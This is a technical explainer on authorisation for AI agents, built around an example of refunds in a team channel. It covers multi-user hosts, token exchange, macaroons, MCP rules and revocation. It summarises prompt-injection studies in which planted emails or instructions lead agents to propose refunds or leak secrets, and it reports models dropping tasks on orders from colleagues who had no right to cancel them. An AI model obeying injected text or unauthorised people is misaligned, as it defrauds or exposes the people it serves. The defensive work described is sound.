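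Separating the model's work by user would close this gap. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes a host that does this in four stages. Before any model runs, ordinary code looks up what each user may see. A mediator then uses authority to decide which instructions take precedence when users disagree, and prepares a plan for each user. Each user gets a worker, a separate run of the model that sees that user's history and shared material but not the other users' histories. Finally, a checker searches each reply for protected text and replaces the reply with a refusal if the recipient may not see that text.

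Harness-MU can also hide tools from a worker whose user lacks permission. If the host lets each worker make calls only in its own user's session, a call from Sam's worker can carry only Sam's identity. Harness-MU takes the users' identities and permissions as given, so it would still need something like aiAuthZ to verify them.

Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models on Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues' multi-user benchmark. The access-control part covered 216 combinations of scenario, message format and attack. No unauthorised user received protected text from any of the four models. Authorised users also got more of what they were entitled to, as their success score rose from 0.60 to 0.99 with the DeepSeek model and from 0.26 to 0.59 with the GPT model.

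The privacy score is perfect partly because of how the benchmark defines a leak. The benchmark counts a leak only when a reply contains a listed string, and the checker removes replies that contain one. Both could miss a reply that revealed a salary in other words. Before the checker acted, the DeepSeek model scored 0.932 for privacy, close to the 0.926 it scored without Harness-MU. For that model, the separate workers seem to have made the assistant more useful, while the checker provided most of the privacy gain.

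In the other part of the test, users gave conflicting instructions and the assistant had to follow the person with the highest authority. The GPT model's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.78 on 368 scenarios. The instructions were about the wording of replies, such as ending with a set phrase, so the result is only indirect evidence about tool calls.

Separate workers cause a problem when people build on each other's messages. If Dana writes "do what Sam suggested", her worker cannot follow the instruction unless the host shows it Sam's message. But if the host puts the whole thread into the shared material, Sam's words can influence a worker that has Dana's authority, much as a planted email could.

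Dana might write "just refund it" to Sam, expecting Sam to pass the order to a colleague, and neither a signature nor a separate worker would show whether she was talking to the assistant. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated room with two people and an agent. In one set of remarks whose wording left the intended listener unclear, two models that had no information about which way the speaker was facing correctly judged whether to answer 56% and 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the models had this information and it pointed to the wrong listener, they followed it at least 85% of the time. For refunds, a host could avoid guessing by acting only on messages that mention the assistant by name.

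### Choosing whose authority applies

Even if the host knows who wrote every message and that each was meant for the assistant, it needs a rule for requests that combine messages from several people. Suppose Sam writes that order 4127 arrived broken and the customer wants $400 back. Dana replies "go ahead". In another thread, Dana asks for a $400 refund and Sam adds that the customer also paid $60 for delivery, so the model proposes $460. Only Dana is allowed to approve refunds of these amounts.

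| Rule | Sam proposes $400, Dana says "go ahead" | Dana asks for $400, Sam raises it to $460 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of the latest speaker | Allow | Refuse |
| Authority of the person who started the task | Refuse | Allow |
| Only permissions that both people have | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dana confirms the exact call | Allow if she confirms | Allow if she confirms |

The latest-speaker rule is the simplest to build, since the host needs only the author of the last message. It correctly ties the refund to Dana when she says "go ahead" about it, but it also ties the refund to her if she was replying to a question about lunch. If Sam asks for a refund and Dana then wishes everyone good morning, Sam's request runs with Dana's rights.

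Using the authority of the person who started the task prevents unrelated messages from changing the outcome. However, it lets other people add to the task under that person's authority, as when Sam added the extra $60 to the $400 Dana asked for. The rule also blocks the refund that Sam proposed and Dana approved, unless the host treats Dana's reply as a new task that she started.

The intersection of permissions is the safest of these rules and the most restrictive. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, so it could reveal salaries that other members of the channel may not see. There is no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that everyone in the channel has. In Dana and Sam's channel, that limit would allow only order lookups, so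 nobody could get a refund there.

That is a sensible limit on what the assistant reveals, because everyone in the channel can read its replies. For an action, the host could count only the people whose messages contributed to the call, but it can't reliably tell which messages influenced a model that has read the whole thread. A cautious host would therefore have to count everyone whose messages the model read, which again rules out refunds in the channel.

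Explicit confirmation handles both exchanges correctly if the host shows Dana the order and the amount and verifies that the answer comes from her. It interrupts Dana and may keep the customer waiting. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex asked the user for permission at least some of the time, but ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model controls a remote browser, did not.

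In a shared thread, the approval request must also reach the right person. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (Salapa, 2026) describes a gateway that posts the call, its arguments and the caller's identity to a place such as a Teams channel, then holds the call until a named approver responds. The gateway does this only for calls that the model has marked as risky, and a second instance of the model can clear those before a person sees them. If the model mistakes Sam's request for Dana's, it may not mark the call as risky, and the gateway would then not ask anyone to approve it.

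### A job that runs overnight

At 6 p.m., Dana asks the assistant to refund every order on the damaged-goods list once the warehouse confirms the list. The confirmation arrives at 2 a.m. Under the latest-speaker rule, the refunds would run on the authority of whoever last wrote in the channel. aiAuthZ requires each call to repeat the identifier of a message that is still active, so it would refuse the refunds unless the operator had set an unusually long lifetime for active messages. It also allows designated system identities, so the job issuing the refunds could sign its own message, but the calls would then carry the job's identity instead of Dana's.

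Salapa runs scheduled jobs in much this way. The gateway applies the same check to an engineer at a terminal, a person who starts a run from a chat, and a scheduled job with its own identity. A job's configuration file names its owner and the groups of tools it needs, so the job can have fewer permissions than Dana. However, those permissions belong to the job, so they stay the same if Dana loses her refund rights, and anyone who can change the job's instructions can use them. A stricter gate would allow these refunds only if the job has permission for them and Dana, the recorded requester, still has the right to approve them.

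Other people may also intervene before the job runs. At seven, Sam might write "don't bother with the refunds". *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation. A team member asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and someone later tries to cancel. Under the paper's rule, only the original requester, someone the requester has named, or someone authorised by the operator's policy may cancel, so a manager has no right to do so by default.

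Six models went through 1,080 test episodes. Without a written policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the task in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83% after a colleague with no right to cancel it told them to drop it. When the requester cancelled the task and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models followed the colleague's message in 67% to 100% of runs. These models came close to following whoever spoke last, though no one had chosen that rule.

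A one-paragraph policy in the prompt raised the share of fully correct responses from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 29% to 49% for gpt-6-luna. When gpt-6-luna also kept a record of its open promises, its share reached 83%. A host could keep such a record itself and use verified identities to decide whose cancellation counts. The host would still depend on the model to recognise an indirect cancellation, such as a remark that the team probably won't need the room.

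The requester-only rule causes trouble if Dana falls ill and has named nobody to act for her. A company might reasonably let Sam pause refunds that Sam isn't authorized to start, because it can pay a delayed refund later but may struggle to recover money it has already sent.

### An action triggered by an email

Suppose Dana has told the assistant to handle complaints as they arrive, and a customer's email leads the model to propose a refund. If the gate counted the customer as a requester, the intersection rule would refuse every such refund, as David C's rule on dropping privileges would. The initiator rule would allow any refund up to Dana's $1,000 limit, including one the customer had invented.

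The email may also claim authority. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests agents with pairs of nearly identical emails. In one pair, the user has asked the assistant to handle scheduling emails for a workshop and send confirmations if ready. One email invites the assistant to confirm, while the other says the assistant already has approval to act. The assistant should answer the invitation because the user's instruction covers it. It should not treat the claimed approval as permission, because the claim comes from the email and not from the user.

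To make this distinction outside the model, the gate needs a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where each piece of content came from. Surapani and colleagues keep the two records separate and would have the gate check both. In the refund case, the authority comes from Dana's standing instruction, while the email supplies only details such as the order number.

The standing instruction can then limit which actions the email can trigger. According to *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a user's trusted request may narrow existing authority but never widen it. Dana could tell the assistant to refund damaged orders up to $50 when the customer writes from the email address on the order. If the host turns these conditions into rules for the gate, the gate blocks a $400 refund requested by email, even though Dana could approve that amount herself. She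 has to set the conditions in advance and handle larger claims personally, and a customer who lies about a broken item can still get $50.

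## How does the requester's identity carry through other agents and services?

In a larger company, the assistant might not pay refunds itself. When Dana requests a $400 refund for order 4127, the assistant passes the request to a payments agent that serves several departments, and that agent calls the payment service. The gate at the assistant's host has verified that the request came from Dana, but the payment service can check only the information sent with the call.

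In the simplest arrangement, each program has its own credential. The assistant logs in to the payments agent as "team assistant", and the payments agent logs in to the payment service as "payments agent". The first login doesn't identify Dana, and the second doesn't identify Dana or the assistant. The payments agent can check whether the assistant may request refunds, and the payment service can check whether the payments agent may issue them, but neither can apply Dana's $1,000 limit. If the first gate let Sam's request through by mistake, no later check would stop it. The payment service would also log every refund in the company under the payments agent's name.

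### Impersonation and delegation

A more reliable method is to trade one token for another at each hop. The trade takes place at an authorisation server, a service that checks who is asking and issues tokens that other services accept. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define the request. For Dana's refund, it could work like this:

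1. Dana signs in, and the assistant's host receives a token that identifies her.
2. The host asks the authorisation server for a token that works at the payments agent. It puts Dana's token in a field called "subject_token", for the party on whose behalf it is asking, and the assistant's own token in "actor_token", for the party that will act.
3. The payments agent receives the new token and makes a similar request. The token it received goes in the subject field and its own goes in the actor field. It also gives the payment service's address and asks for the right to issue refunds.
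4. The authorisation server validates both tokens, applies the company's rules and returns a token for the payment service. In the standard's own example, such a token lasts one minute.

The actor field is optional, and the authorisation server decides what the new token contains. If the token identifies only Dana, the payments agent is impersonating her, and the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. If the token identifies Dana as the subject and the payments agent as the actor, Dana has delegated to the agent, and the payment service receives both identities.

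| What the payments agent presents | Whom the payment service can identify | Limits it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Its own credential | The payments agent | The agent's |
| An impersonation token | Dana | Dana's |
| A delegation token | Dana and the payments agent | Dana's and the agent's |

A company might let Dana refund up to $1,000 but cap agents at $200. If an agent used an impersonation token to request a $400 refund, the payment service would allow it because the call would look like Dana's own. Impersonation may still be the practical choice for an older service that recognises only human users, and the authorisation server can restrict the token to one purpose, a short period or a single use.

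A delegation token can also list earlier actors, such as the assistant, inside the entry for the current one. The standard treats these earlier entries as informational, so the payment service should not base its decision on them. If the company wants to refuse refunds that came through a particular assistant, the authorisation server has to apply that rule when it issues the token.

In a token exchange, a request that lists several rights and several services covers every right at every service. If the payments agent requested "read" and "refund" for both the order system and the payment service, it would be asking for four permissions when it may need only two. The original token also stays valid after the exchange unless it is single-use, so the payments agent could exchange it again. If the authorisation server does not authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen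 token can exchange it for others.

Every later token also depends on the host having attached Dana's token to the right request in the first place.

### Where a token works, who can use it and what it allows

A token passes through several programs on its way to the payment service, and any of them could copy it. Suppose the assistant also uses a parcel-tracking server run by a delivery firm. If the firm receives a token that every service accepts, it can use that token to request a refund.

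Restricting the token's audience prevents this. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) defines a parameter that a client uses to identify the service it is requesting access to. The authorisation server can then set that service as the token's audience. When the delivery firm presents its token to the payment service, the payment service rejects it because the audience is wrong.

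The restriction fails if the payment service skips the check. It also does not help if someone copies a token meant for the payment service, for example from a log file, because that token is still a bearer credential there.

A sender-constrained credential closes this gap by requiring the sender to prove that it holds a private key. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), specified in RFC 9449. The payments agent creates a private and a public key, and the authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the agent signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a one-off identifier and a hash of the token. The payment service checks the signature against the public key whose fingerprint is in the token. A thief who has copied the token but not the private key cannot produce the signed statement.

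RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS to tie the token to the encrypted connection instead. The payments agent presents a certificate when it connects, and the payment service accepts the token only if it contains the fingerprint of that certificate.

The signed statement in DPoP does not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the order number and amount. More importantly, the payments agent has the right key even when its model has followed a planted instruction. If that instruction leads it to request $4,000, the agent will sign the request just as it would sign Dana's, and only a narrower permission would block it.

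Attenuation means narrowing a permission when passing it on, so that the recipient can do no more than the giver. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder do this without contacting the issuer. They use an HMAC, the same kind of keyed code that aiAuthZ uses to sign messages. The payment service has a secret key k and writes a permission m, "refunds for Dana, up to $1,000". It gives the assistant m together with

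s₀ = HMAC(k, m).

The assistant adds a condition c₁, "order 4127 only, at most $400", and computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

It sends m, c₁ and s₁ to the payments agent, but keeps s₀. Before calling the payment service, the payments agent adds a second condition c₂, "before 14:05", and computes

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).

The payment service receives m, both conditions and s₂. It repeats the three calculations, starting from its own key. If the result equals s₂, nobody has altered the permission or removed a condition, and the service then checks that the refund meets every condition.

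To remove the $400 limit, the payments agent would need s₀, which it cannot compute from s₁. It could add a condition of "at most $5,000", but the refund would still have to satisfy the $400 limit.

An ordinary macaroon is a bearer credential, so anyone who copies the final version before 14:05 can request the $400 refund, unless one of the conditions also requires proof that the requester holds a key. The conditions don't identify who added them, so the payment service could trace the permission back to its own key without learning which agents had handled it. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding a secret that could create one. Agents can narrow both kinds of token without involving the issuer, which is convenient but makes the tokens harder to withdraw.

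### What the MCP specification requires

If the payments agent offers its functions through Model Context Protocol (MCP), the revision of 28 July 2026 settles some of these matters. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorisation optional. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, so everyone may share one company key.

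When a server uses authorisation over HTTP, the client must name that server in a parameter of both its authorisation request and its token request, even if the authorisation server does not support the parameter. The client must send the token with every HTTP request, and the server must check that the token was meant for it and reject any other. A payments agent that followed these rules would refuse a token meant for the delivery firm.

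The payments agent also must not forward the token it received. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for the next service, issued by that service's own authorisation server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. If a server accepts and forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can use the server as a relay to extract data. Clients may also bypass limits on the number or content of requests, and the next service's logs may show the wrong source.

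The ban protects the boundary between services but does not preserve Dana's identity across it. The specification requires a separate token but does not require that token to identify her. The payments agent could therefore comply by using its own credential at the payment service, as in the simplest arrangement. Token exchange would preserve her identity, but the specification does not require it. The specification also leaves the workings of the authorisation server to implementers, has clients send tokens in a bearer header without requiring proof that they hold a key, and recommends short token lifetimes but does not require them.

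Another rule covers servers that connect many clients to one outside service, sometimes under a single client identifier that leaves the service unable to tell the clients apart. Model Context Protocol describes an attack that exploits this. Dana first approves a genuine client, and the outside service stores a cookie recording her consent. An attacker then registers a new client with the connecting server and sends Dana a link. When she opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The attacker receives a code, exchanges it for a token, and can act as Dana. To prevent this, the connecting server must get Dana's approval for each client separately before sending her to the outside service.

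The July revision also says that clients dealing with several authorisation servers must store the credentials they registered with each one separately and never reuse them elsewhere (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An optional extension, which Model Context Protocol has accepted in final form, lets a company use its existing identity system to control which servers employees' clients may reach.

Many servers don't follow even the basic rules. A survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, cited in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), found that more than 40% exposed tools with no authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

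### Narrowing permissions at every hop

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a gateway for agents. They assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, and measure how much the agent can still do. Their proposed broker combines the protections that OAuth and macaroons supply separately. Whenever one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new, short-lived token with narrower rights. It ties the token to the receiving program's workload identity, a cryptographic identity for running software. Only that program may use the token or request to pass it on. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and records the chain of agents.

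The researchers compared this with a set-up in which all agents share one broad bearer credential. In 2,000 random scenarios, each with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the shared credential and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The 1.5 is just the average size of the delegated tasks. It confirms that the broker enforces a narrow grant, but a real company might struggle to write grants that narrow.

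The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design. In a separate test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity succeeded with a stolen token, so the protection depends on the security of the system that issues those identities. The tests used no live model, and the researchers have not released the code.

They also looked for eight protections, including a traceable chain of authority and narrowing at each hop, in existing software. They ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of these frameworks supplied any of the protections by default. They assessed MCP from its specification, but their tables conflict. One lists partial support for key rotation and revocation but none for audit, while another lists the reverse. Both show that MCP does not narrow permissions from one agent to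 the next.

Narrow permissions can still be dangerous in combination. An agent that may read customer records and send outside emails can send the records to anyone. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore keeps a list of forbidden combinations for the whole session. A scope has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations X. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope is

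(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The payments agent can use only resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it must respect every prohibition in either scope. Since the record of past actions covers the session, the assistant can't read the customer records and then have the payments agent email them.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach stays the same or shrinks each time one agent delegates to another. Each resource has an impact score, and an agent can reach the resource only if that score is within its remaining budget. Delegation takes an intersection of permitted resources, which cannot add any. The remaining budget can't grow either, because the recipient's ceiling can't be higher than the giver's and the recipient inherits the amount already used. A second proof covers forbidden combinations of actions, but it holds only if X, the set of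 forbidden pairs, includes at least one necessary pair of actions for every prohibited outcome and the gate handles requests one at a time.

Muruaga tested the design independently of a model's own resistance to attack by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one in 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. Attempts to steal data or money succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the gate, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The gate also reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulated records or bookings from 90.5% to 12.1%.

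The gate's protection depends heavily on the list of combinations. On InjecAgent, another public benchmark, the gate stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks, but when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The benchmark's other 510 attacks attempted direct harm, and 60.4% of them succeeded even with the full list, mostly because a single permitted action was enough. The gate does not check argument values, so it would need a separate check to distinguish a $400 refund from a $4,000 one. An attacker can also get around the gate by reading data in one session and sending it in another.

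Across 949 pairs, the gate lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's user-task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve calls that needed approval. A company might accept this reduction for its payments agent while using looser rules for agents that only look up orders.

### When the permitted recipient is the leak

The payments agent may need to email the customer to confirm the refund, which requires permission to send text outside the company. A planted instruction could then make the agent include something the customer should not read. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) shows why narrowing the agent's permissions cannot fully solve this.

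In DelegateGuard, a grant records its holder and purpose, which labelled data the holder may move, and which operations and destinations they may use. It also records how many more times they may delegate and whether the grant has been revoked. A delegated grant must stay within the original on every point and allow fewer further delegations. Before each action, the gate checks that the action fits the grant and that every grant above it in the chain is still active.

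In a first test, the gate blocked all 45 prepared violations and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. This mainly shows that the code follows its rules, since each violation named a forbidden destination, widened a grant or used a revoked one. The researchers then gave planted instructions to two small open models, which proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the gate blocked all of these actions.

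In a longer test, agents exchanged messages and tried again after a refusal. The number of attacked workflows that leaked fell from 38 of 45 to nine, and every legitimate task still finished. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent was allowed to comment in a public repository and revealed a secret security flaw in a comment.

The researchers prove that a gate cannot prevent some leaks of this kind if it ignores a message's content and length and bases its decision only on the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants.

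1. Take a destination that the agent may write to and an outsider can read. The gate must permit some harmless message there, with a particular set of those six values.
2. Replace the harmless text with a secret, leaving the six values unchanged.
3. The gate has the same information as before, so it makes the same decision and permits the message.
4. The outsider reads the secret.

Since the gate doesn't check length either, the secret can be as long as the destination allows. A length limit would reduce how much each message could reveal but would not identify the secret.

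The second step assumes the labels stay the same when the text changes. If labels followed the data reliably, and the grant did not allow the secret's label at that destination, the gate could refuse the second message. The result therefore applies when a label is lost or when the agent needs sensitive data to do its job. In the code-review workflow, the grant allowed data about the secret flaw to reach the public comment. A refund email might likewise draw on an order record that also contains the company's suspicions about the customer.

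A filter that blocked any message containing the secret prevented every leak in a set of 26 harder attacks, but it blocked four of five legitimate messages. DelegateGuard blocked no legitimate messages but let three leaks through. The researchers recommend adding content checks for destinations that outsiders can read, though they have not yet tested that combination.

A simple list of allowed destinations let the same three leaks through. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, five in which an agent acted after someone had cancelled the task and five in which an agent sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. Its advantage depends on a careful first grant. Adding one outside destination "for convenience" let 30 of the 45 original attacks succeed.

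### Checking the program at the other end

A payments agent with a valid token may still send it to the wrong software. The payment service's operator could have replaced the program at the same address or gone back to an older version with a known flaw. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that OAuth shows that a client is allowed to call a service, but not which program will handle the call.

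Their design adds a check for risky calls. A verifier examines evidence about the program expected to handle the refund, such as measurements of its software. If the program passes, another component issues a lease, a short-lived permission for one bounded call. The lease is tied to the caller's key and to that program, and it limits the tool, the argument values and any further services the program may contact. A gate at the payment service checks all of this immediately before the refund code runs.

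The researchers compared five designs on four legitimate tasks and six kinds of misuse, with ten repetitions of each. All five designs allowed every legitimate task. An OAuth token alone didn't stop any misuse, and neither did checking the program only when the client connected. Narrow permissions without a check on the program stopped four of the six kinds. Rules about the content and order of calls stopped five, and the full design stopped all six.

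Another experiment removed one check at a time. Without proof of the caller's key, 20 of 190 attacks succeeded, all involving replayed tokens or leases moved from one client to another. Narrow limits and a short lifetime did not stop those attacks, which supports treating key possession as a separate protection. The gate stopped every attack that relied on a change after the program's examination when evidence could be no more than 50 milliseconds old, but none when the limit was five seconds.

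The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and the main experiments simulated both the key proof and the examination of the program. On a local set-up, the full design raised the 95th-percentile time for a normal call from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. Examining real hardware would probably take longer.

### Drafts for a common standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force approved token exchange and resource indicators as proposed standards after public review. Several 2026 texts apply similar ideas to agents, but like Das's proposal, they are individual drafts, not standards, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it.

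Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, warns against using one piece of evidence to settle several questions. A certificate may show that the payments agent sent a call, but it does not show that Dana asked for the refund or was entitled to it. A continuing session does not show that she delegated anything. Bu recommends that protocol designers specify, for each claim, who verifies it, how recent the evidence must be and what happens if the check fails. The draft is a method for reviewing protocols and does not define a new token or protocol.

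Valid evidence can also be attached to the wrong request. If the company runs two shops through the same payment service, a genuine token for a refund at one shop might work at the other. Okutomi (2026) calls this "context diversion" in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* and proposes that the payment service accept a call only if the grant, the key proof and the current connection all relate to the same interaction. The service would take the expected shop and task from its own policy, not from the caller's description.

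Okutomi also identifies a limit of key proofs between agents. If the assistant's host creates the payments agent and keeps a copy of its private key, the host can sign calls as the payments agent. These signatures would be valid, and the payment service could not distinguish them from the agent's own. Ruling this out requires separate evidence that only the payments agent has access to the key.

Other drafts differ on how much needs to be new. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, would apply existing standards instead of defining new protocols. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that those standards lack a consistent way to represent who acts for whom. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) would extend key-bound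 tokens beyond HTTP, including to MCP. For now, if the payments agent belongs to another company, the two companies have to agree on how a token will identify Dana, the assistant and the agent that finally requests the refund.

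## How can a permission be withdrawn after it has been issued?

At 2 p.m., Dana moves from finance to marketing, and her manager ends her right to approve refunds. The assistant still holds a token from that morning, which permits refunds of up to $1,000 on Dana's behalf until 6 p.m. At 3 p.m., it uses the token to request a $400 refund from the payment service.

The payment service checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time, the audience and the amount. The manager's decision changed none of these, so the token still passes at three, as it would have at noon, and the service pays. The same is true of any token that a service can check without contacting anyone, because the signature only shows what the issuer had decided when it signed. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture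 Labs, describes revoking a purely offline token as "extremely hard or even impossible".

If the payment service kept a list of people who may approve refunds, the company could delete Dana's entry and her next check would fail. With a capability, the holder keeps the permission instead and may copy it or pass it on, which makes it harder to revoke. *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974), a thesis on capability-based operating systems, describes this conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later.

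Some current products still leave revocation out. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a host gate that admits an MCP server if the server publishes a document with a trusted signature. The document has no expiry date of its own, and the paper leaves revoking individual documents to future work. A company that lost confidence in one server could stop trusting the key that signed its document, but the gate would then reject every other server that relied on that key.

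To withdraw Dana's permission, the company needs something it can switch off between the token and the money, a way to send the payment service newer information, or a token that expires soon.

| Mechanism | Who must be reachable for a refund to go through | What happens in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarder | The forwarder | All refunds stop |
| Revocation list | Nobody, while the service accepts its last copy | Newly cancelled tokens keep working |
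| Query to the issuer | The issuer, on every call | The service refuses every call or accepts tokens unchecked |
| Pushed notice | Nobody | A service that misses the notice keeps accepting the token |
| Short expiry | The issuer, at each renewal | Tokens run out and refunds stop |
| Epoch | Whoever keeps the current counter, unless the service has a copy | A service with an old copy accepts old tokens |

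### An intermediary that can be switched off

Redell's solution was indirection. The company gives the assistant a capability for a small forwarding program, which holds the real capability for the payment service and passes calls along. The company keeps a separate control that switches the forwarder off. After two o'clock the assistant still has its capability, but its calls stop at the forwarder. The company doesn't have to find any copies of the assistant's capability, because they all go through the same forwarder.

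Forwarders can also form a chain. If the assistant gives the payments agent a second forwarder that passes requests through the assistant's own, the assistant can cut off the payments agent and keep its own access. If the company switches off the assistant's forwarder, both lose access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) lists the belief that capability-based access cannot be revoked as one of three common misconceptions.

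The forwarder has to handle every call, so if it crashes, legitimate refunds stop too. It also has to check the responses, because if the payment service returns a direct link for amending the refund, the assistant can use that link later without going through the forwarder.

A gateway that holds the company's only payment credential, as Kodathala recommends, works the same way. Once the company deletes Dana's grant at the gateway, the next call in her name fails. This is probably the simplest arrangement for a company that runs both the assistant and the gate. It doesn't help with tokens that have already left the company.

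### Telling the issuer

In OAuth, a client presents an access token to a service and uses a refresh token to get new access tokens from the authorisation server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a client cancels either kind of token. The client, here the assistant's host, sends the token to the authorisation server along with its own credentials. The server confirms that it issued the token to this client, invalidates it and reports success.

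The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends that they support cancelling access tokens. If a server supports both, cancelling Dana's refresh token should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant. If it can cancel only refresh tokens, the cancellation stops the assistant from getting a new access token, but the one it already has works until six.

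If the server replies that it is unavailable, the host must assume that the token still exists and may try again later. A success reply does not prove that the intended token was cancelled, because the server also reports success for a token it considers invalid. A host that sent the wrong string by mistake would get the same reply as one that had cancelled Dana's token.

Success also means only that the issuer has acted. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that the cancellation may reach some servers before others. If the payment service checks tokens itself, it needs a further exchange with the issuer to receive the cancellation immediately, and the standard does not define that exchange.

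### How the payment service finds out

With a revocation list, the issuer publishes the identifiers of cancelled tokens, and each service periodically downloads a copy. Website certificates have long used such lists. A newer format from the web standards body W3C, the Bitstring Status List, keeps the list small by storing each credential's status at a position in a long string of bits. If the issuer's site goes down, the payment service can continue to process refunds using its last copy, but it will also accept any token cancelled since that copy was made. Even when everything is working, a service that downloads the list every hour may accept Dana's token for almost an hour after her move.

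The payment service could instead check each token with the authorisation server as it arrives. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines this exchange. The service sends the token to the server, which checks whether it has expired or been revoked and, if it is signed, whether the signature is valid. The reply contains a true-or-false field called "active" and can also state whose token it is and what it permits. The server returns "false" for a token that has been revoked, that it does not recognise or that this service is not allowed to query, and it should not disclose which of these applies.

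Introspection lets the payment service check a token's current status with the authorisation server, but it requires a network request for every refund. If the server is down, the payment service must either refuse all refunds or accept tokens it can't check. Caching the server's answers for a few minutes reduces the load and covers short outages, but Richer notes that it also reduces "liveness". With a five-minute cache, Dana's token may work for up to five minutes after the company has cancelled it.

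The issuer can also push a notice to every service as soon as something changes, so no refund has to wait for a lookup. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a protocol for such notices called the Shared Signals Framework. However, a service that misses a notice will keep accepting the token.

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested a failure of this kind on 16 cloud machines. An open-source login server, Keycloak, sent revocation notices to two receivers, and each receiver passed them on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored the notice and reported success to Keycloak, but its four gateways let through all 112 test calls, each of which changed a file or a database. The other four gateways refused all 113 of theirs.

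The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. When the link worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. Otherwise, about half the calls got through, but that share follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers and does not indicate how often real notices go missing. The experiment shows that a success message from a receiver does not prove that the gates have changed.

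Liu and colleagues also had a receiver fetch its notices from Keycloak, which worked as well as having Keycloak push them. But fetching would not have recovered the blocked notice, because Keycloak had already recorded it as delivered. A payment service could protect itself by refusing refunds whenever it has received nothing from the issuer for a set time, though an outage at the issuer would then stop refunds.

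### Short lifetimes and epochs

If tokens expire quickly, the authorisation server can withdraw a permission without sending a notice. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes. The assistant has to renew Dana's token throughout the day, and the server refuses the first renewal after two o'clock. The old token works until then, and an agent can make many calls in five minutes. The server must be available at every renewal, but a short outage between renewals does no harm.

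The company still has to cancel the right to renew, because a short-lived access token gives little protection if its holder also has a refresh token that remains valid for months.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines expiry with revocation and a limit on the number of calls. In its example banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The signature can be checked offline, but the gateway also looks up whether the token has been revoked or already used.

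An epoch is a counter that advances when authority changes. Suppose the counter for Dana's refund rights is at 7, and the company writes that number into every refund token it issues for her. When she moves, the counter advances to 8, and the payment service refuses any token marked 7. This revokes all her earlier refund tokens at once, so the company doesn't need a list of them.

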